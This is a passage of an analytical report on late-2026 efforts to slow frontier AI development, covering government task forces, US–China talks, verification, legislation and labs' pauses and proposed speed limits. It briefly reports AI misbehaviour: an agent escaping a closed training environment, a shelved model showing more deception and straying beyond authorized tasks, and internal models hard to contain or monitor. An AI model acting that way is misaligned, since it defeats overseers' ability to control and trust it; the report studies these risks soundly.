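Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biology and other technology with military uses, and the control and accountability of models. The pace of development is not on that list, although the third area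 could include it. The task force is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

### What the developers asked for and what they got

Parts of the administration's program look like what Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had asked for that summer and autumn. Amodei himself wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had started working with. The closest matches are in the measures that do least to restrain speed:

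| Request | What the administration did | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models before release, with power to limit access | Voluntary review before release | Could delay a release, but not internal use |
| Embedded evaluators in every frontier company, under a legal duty | Voluntary outside auditors at six companies | None, unless a company acts on the findings |
| Government help for developers to coordinate their pace | Dismissed a broad antitrust exemption as "moat-digging" | None |
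| Agreements with China, and ways to verify them | A dialogue and an incident channel | None |

An auditor could indirectly slow a company down. If one reported in February that a laboratory could not contain its agents, the directors might delay the next training run, but they would be free to proceed. On the morning of the lunch, Trump had promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risks. The accord does not change those dynamics, which helps explain why Huang and Amodei could both sign it.

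### Would China match a slowdown?

Bessent argues both that China would keep going if the United States slowed down alone and that it would refuse to slow down even as part of a deal.

The first is probably right. Chinese developers are behind and would gain by catching up while their rivals waited. The Chinese government also treats AI as a strategic asset. According to AsiaOne, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, though it exempted technology that was already public and said one aim was to prevent misuse.

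How much the United States would lose by slowing down if China did not depends on the size of the American lead. Trump says that the United States is leading "by a lot". In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind, but in July 2026 Kimi K3 reached the frontier, according to Axios. By December the best publicly released Chinese models were again some months behind the best American ones. China was stronger in open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI. American laboratories also had better models that they had not released, so their lead may have been longer than the public models suggested.

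Suppose the United States leads China by six months and China keeps its present speed. If American developers drop to half speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. Gaining the extra year that Amodei wanted could take two years at half speed, which would leave the United States six months behind.

This overstates the loss somewhat. Catching up is easier than leading, so Chinese progress might slow near the frontier, especially if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models. They also have fewer advanced chips. Even so, Bessent has a strong case against a long slowdown by the United States alone, though a weak one against a short slowdown. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning could have reduced the lead by at most two weeks.

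Bessent's fear is also hard to reconcile with Trump's confidence. If the United States leads by a lot, it can give up some of that lead for safety. If it barely leads, it cannot safely slow down alone, but it has more to gain from an agreement.

The second prediction, that China would refuse a deal, is untested. The United States is not known to have offered China a joint limit on AI capability. Trump said in September that he had not wanted to cooperate much: "Why would I want to do anything?" *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman had called that month for a compact between the United States and China.

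China's statements leave room for talks without promising a slowdown. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation and called for a balance between development and security. The head of the Chinese developer Z.ai signed that year's call to prohibit superintelligence, though no head of a leading American developer did. A government can easily endorse safety in general, and none of this shows that Beijing would accept a limit on Chinese laboratories.

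China would have little reason to agree to a freeze at present levels, which would leave it permanently second. A common ceiling would suit it better, because Chinese developers could keep advancing until they reached it. China might also ask for advanced chips in return. Granting that request would conflict with Amodei's position that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He can argue that the controls give China a reason to negotiate, but they do so only if Washington is willing to relax them eventually.

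### What Trump and Xi put in writing

When Xi visited Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Amodei praised both steps in his November essay. An incident channel lets one government warn the other that a rogue system is loose, or assure it that an attack was an accident, which could stop a mistake from turning into a military crisis. However, each side chooses what to report, and the channel does not restrain the training of new models.

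Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the accounts of that meeting differ:

- Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.
- China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America.

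The White House had put a similar agreement in writing in November 2024, after Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go much further, since it covers all military decisions, but without a text nobody can say what either country accepted. "Human control" is also vague, since it could mean that a person approves each strike or only that somebody can switch the system off.

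None of the three accounts mentions the speed of development. A country could promise to keep humans in charge of weapons and still race to build much more capable models. The Shenzhen talks are therefore some evidence that China will discuss AI risk with the United States, but almost no evidence about whether it would slow down.

### What inspectors would have to check

If China and the United States agreed on a limit, each would want proof that the other was keeping to it. They would first need to know where the advanced chips were. American export records cover only part of China's supply, because Chinese companies also buy smuggled chips and chips that Huawei makes in China. Satellite images can show large data centers, but not what type of chip is inside or who owns it.

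Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, especially since developers adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task a huge number of times, which from outside looks much like answering customers. Inspectors could ask a laboratory to log its computing, then rerun a random sample themselves to check the log. They would need the code, the data and perhaps the weights, which each country fears the other will steal. Both countries would be even less willing to open military data centers.

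A limit on compute would also weaken over time. Amodei guessed in 2025 that training costs were falling fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train now would take 25,000 a year later and about 6,000 the year after that. The limit in an agreement would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

A ban on AI-run AI research would be the hardest to verify, because many of the experiments are small. Embedded evaluators could help, but each government would have to trust people working inside the other's laboratories. A more realistic first agreement might cover only the largest training runs, which are easiest to detect. It would miss smaller violations but could still slow the most expensive part of the race.

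These difficulties are good reasons to start building the tools early, as the July petition asked. They also weaken the claim that a treaty could have been ready by the end of 2026 if politicians had wanted one.

### Congress and the midterm elections

Congress had passed no law on the pace of AI by early December. According to Duball, Speaker Johnson said in September that the recommendations of an earlier House task force had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology, and he called agreement on AI "elusive". Gonzalez reported that experts feared time to regulate was running out before the November midterm elections.

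In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar offered the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the White House accord, it would directly limit AI capabilities.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) states the main objection in its title. The bill's list of precursors causes this problem, but the bill could hardly work without one. A ban on finished superintelligence alone, like the prohibition campaigners proposed in 2025, could come too late. A ban that takes effect earlier has to rely on warning signs, and some existing models may already show them. Congress could narrow the list and risk missing a dangerous system, or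 keep it broad and prohibit useful ones.

Bessent's objection also applies to the bill, since an American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory. The pro-slowdown campaign Team Human, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a public movement, answers this objection by demanding an international agreement rather than a national ban.

After the Democrats won the midterms, Casar called a narrower measure a priority for the next Congress. It would ban recursive self-improvement, the process that most worried Amodei and Pachocki. This is more precise than a ban on superintelligence and is close to the "speed limits" that Amodei proposed for legislation the same month. Companies could still improve their models by other means. Lawmakers would still have to define automated research.

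The elections made such a law easier to introduce than to enact. Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Some Republicans distrust the AI companies but do not necessarily support a slowdown. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported.

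### Europe and Britain

European leaders were more worried about falling behind. At their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on November 13, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen talked about seven large computing centers that would cost about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. At the end of the month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, EUbusiness reported. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not limit how quickly they may build new ones.

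Britain tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute. Neither the British government nor the EU is known to have asked developers to slow down in the autumn of 2026. Their consent alone would not have been enough for a slowdown, since nearly all the companies at the frontier were American or Chinese.

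## Whether the developers slowed down, September to December 2026

No law limited the pace of AI, so the companies decided for themselves whether to slow down in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI shelved one model and interrupted the training of others, and Anthropic postponed training its next generation. Both also released stronger models in November, and Google released four in seven weeks.

| Date | Company | What it did |
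|---|---|---|
| September 3 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models |
| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| October 28 | Google | Opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| By November 17 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
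| November 18 | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Announced that it had delayed training its next generation |

### What OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. In 2025 it was hard to find a developer that had made a real sacrifice for safety. Giving up a model weeks before its planned release is a better example of such a sacrifice than publishing a policy. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers soon had a replacement.

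Shelving a model restricts its release more than its development. OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the pause on November 30 and said it had come "at a real competitive cost". The pause appears to have been separate from the halt that *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stayed at the front despite the September pause, since by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly tied for the lead on one broad measure of capability.

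OpenAI also wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Google gave no sign of slowing its releases. The number of models it released is a poor measure of progress, though, because a new model can be cheaper without being more capable. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall, but found that as a coding agent it scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task.

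### Did capability grow more slowly?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, set a record of 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on November 9. The best score rose 5 points in those 67 days, a rate of about 27 points a year. It had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. On this calculation, the frontier advanced almost twice as fast as before while executives were calling for it to slow.

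Two scores are a weak basis for that conclusion, because over such a short time a small error changes the annual rate a lot. If each score could be off by one point, the true gain would be between 3 and 7 points, or between 16 and 38 points a year. The choice of dates also inflates the rate, because both are days on which a company released a record-breaking model, and the best score stays flat between such releases. Ending the calculation on December 5, with the record still at 174, gives about 20 points a year. If no model beats 174 before about January 11, the rate since September will have fallen back to the old trend.

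GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 by November 17, so OpenAI also gained about 5 points in 75 days or less, even though it shelved a model and paused some training during that time. This makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 was a fluke. The index shows no sign of a slowdown, but it is too early to say that progress has accelerated.

It is also too early for the index to show much effect from the September appeals. Developers had probably made most of the important decisions about their autumn models before then, so any effect should appear in the 2027 models.

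Public scores can also misrepresent the pace of research inside the companies. If a laboratory holds back its best model, the index may stop rising while research continues at full speed, then jump when the laboratory releases several months of progress at once, even though research has not accelerated. There was such a gap between public and internal models in September, when OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model was stronger than Astra.

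### How much of the research AI was doing

Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. In an October securities filing, covered by Infobae, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

The 26% figure is more useful than the share of code, because leading a project requires more judgment than writing a program somebody has asked for. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings may overstate what Claude did. The figure also does not directly measure the speedup. If the part Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helped people with the other 74%, so the true gain could be larger.

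According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said a few weeks before the end of November that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. The company's February policy defined that threshold as a model able to compress two years of progress into one.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed that to more computing power and investment.

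In an interview published on November 29, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. His statement can be true without contradicting the October finding, because Google had released more models since then, and because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster, for example if the problems are getting harder. The October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes new figures, since it rests on measurements over time, unlike Kavukcuoglu's remark. Even new figures would be evidence only about Google, and Anthropic may have handed more of its research to AI.

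### Doubts inside and outside the companies

On November 24 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

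OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic's answer is better, because the July attack came from inside OpenAI. Keeping models internal would also add to the concentration of power that Zuckerberg had warned about.

"Many" employees could mean a few dozen or a few thousand, and outsiders cannot examine the tests they described. But their account fits what both companies had already disclosed, and employees who own shares have little reason to say their company cannot sell its best product.

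Six days earlier, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to them.

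Anthropic's own figures support the factual part of the charge. The company warned about self-improvement in June and September, and between those warnings, the share of research that Claude led grew quickly. The label "not safe" is less informative, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and they may have meant different things by it. It also leaves open whether any rival is safer.

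Anthropic is not known to have answered the statement point by point, but Amodei defended the company's strategy on November 30. He conceded "a real tension" in it, because a careful company influences its rivals more if it leads, and leading accelerates the field. He thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy, and explained one way it works. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he wrote, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

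That is a plausible mechanism, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators within a day of Anthropic in September. But a rival can copy an evaluation program much more easily than it can give up its fastest route to a better model, and the critics were mainly worried about whether rivals would give up that route.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

Amodei's defense was part of a longer essay, the sequel to his three-step plan of September. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which was the first step. He now proposed five principles for laws covering companies at or near the frontier. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) summarized them in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*:

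| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, with power to block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company with employee-like access, as bank supervisors do |
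| Speed limit | Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Companies may not train or deploy a model past set levels of capability unless safety and security have kept up |

In June Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. He was now willing to let it stop a training run, which would directly slow development. In a second article, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train. He notes that Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

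A license to train strengthens the charge of regulatory capture. The law would exempt companies far from the frontier, but a company catching up would need a regulator's approval at about the point when it began to threaten the leaders. The leaders would need approval too, probably sooner, since they would reach each level of capability first. The rule's fairness would depend on whether the regulator applied the same standard to both.

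In September Amodei had considered limiting the compute that companies use for capability research. By November he preferred limits based on what models can do, because developers would benefit from making their models safer. Nvidia would probably prefer these limits too, since they would not directly restrict its sales. But they are harder to check than a count of chips, because evaluators must find out what a model can do, often after training has begun.

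Amodei had also changed his mind about state AI laws. In 2025 he was prepared to let a national standard replace them. He now thought a federal law should mainly set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Under his proposal, complying with the federal law would not protect a company from being sued.

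### How the speed limit would work

The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Today a company can finish training a model and set it to work on the next one the same day. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days whenever the new model is significantly more powerful. Anthropic would begin with an experimental 14-day wait, which it might extend. During that time it would not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but could use it for safety and security work.

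Staff can continue their research during a wait because they still have the previous model. If the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast, then in a 14-day wait they would do what would have taken 9.3 days with the new model, losing less than five days. They would lose 20 days in a 60-day wait and 30 in a 90-day wait.

The rule would restrain a company much more if self-improvement became very fast. With a 90-day wait, a company could set a new model to work on its successor at most about four times a year, however quickly the models worked. The limit would be about six times a year with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. The longer waits would prevent the runaway process that worries Amodei, in which one generation follows another within weeks, but Anthropic's own 14-day version would allow it.

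In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote that 14 days was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared the companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 was closer. If the decisive stage takes six more generations of Claude, as Häggström optimistically assumes, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The lost research time would be even shorter, about 28 days in the example above.

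The criticism is fair if Anthropic stops at 14 days. But the short wait could still be a useful trial, because the company would learn how to enforce such a rule on its own staff. It would have to decide when training has ended, which models count as an advance, and whether an experiment on alignment also improves capability. A legislature would need to answer the same questions, because otherwise a company could avoid the limit by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

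### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to allow time to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, whereas OpenAI had stopped training after something went wrong. He added that he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

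Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Some headlines merged this pause, which keeps finished models from the public, with the other measure, which delays the building of a model. The release pause did not affect Fable 5.2, which was already on sale.

The company had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The transfers may matter more than the delay, because staff who stay in their new jobs will keep working on safety after training resumes.

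"A six-week delay is very substantial", Amodei wrote, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is three times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer, but much shorter than the extra year or two that he had said researchers could use. At the rates calculated above, the Epoch index would rise between about 1.6 and 3 points in six weeks, so outsiders may struggle to detect the delay in the scores even if Anthropic's next model is delayed by the full six weeks.

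Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although the company had long argued that a developer that slowed down alone would suffer for it. Investors may have judged the delay too short to matter. They may also have been reacting to something else, such as rumors, which the company had not confirmed, that it had found new ways to break encryption.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

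Amodei wanted to slow AI development, but he still considered stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believed it could be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". In a June article, Anthropic had said the world would benefit from being able to pause temporarily. The two positions are compatible if he was now rejecting only a general halt with no agreed end, but he was clearly less interested in a pause than the article had suggested.

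Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, objected to the third reason in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and Lifland thought that making them that small would take many years of slowing down. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown inside the United States could not provide enough time, and an international agreement would probably be necessary.

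He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would have the United States resume, but go no faster than needed to stay ahead. This plan would use up part of the American lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. The risk would be small if the pause lasted a few weeks, but pausing through a year of talks could use up the whole lead.

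Lifland's criticism of the "very small" risk is harder to answer. Hubinger had admitted in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei is surely right that people can reduce the danger by building AI carefully, but it does not follow that they can make the danger very small within the time available. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

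### OpenAI's alternative

Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The warmest response from a rival was an indirect one, *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published hours after Amodei's essay appeared. It called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

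OpenAI favors measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores. Amodei credited OpenAI for it. Perplexity is hard to manipulate if evaluators keep the test text secret, and it can show progress before a model becomes a finished product. But two models that predict text equally well can have very different abilities, because reinforcement learning can teach one of them to use tools, plan long tasks or attack computer systems. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss the abilities involved in the July incident.

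Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where to set it. Since OpenAI's monitoring was already getting weaker in September, the company might be close to that limit. They also named nobody to check compliance and no penalty for exceeding the limit, whereas Amodei wanted an agency that could stop a training run. As of early December, neither Google nor Nvidia is known to have replied to Amodei's proposals.
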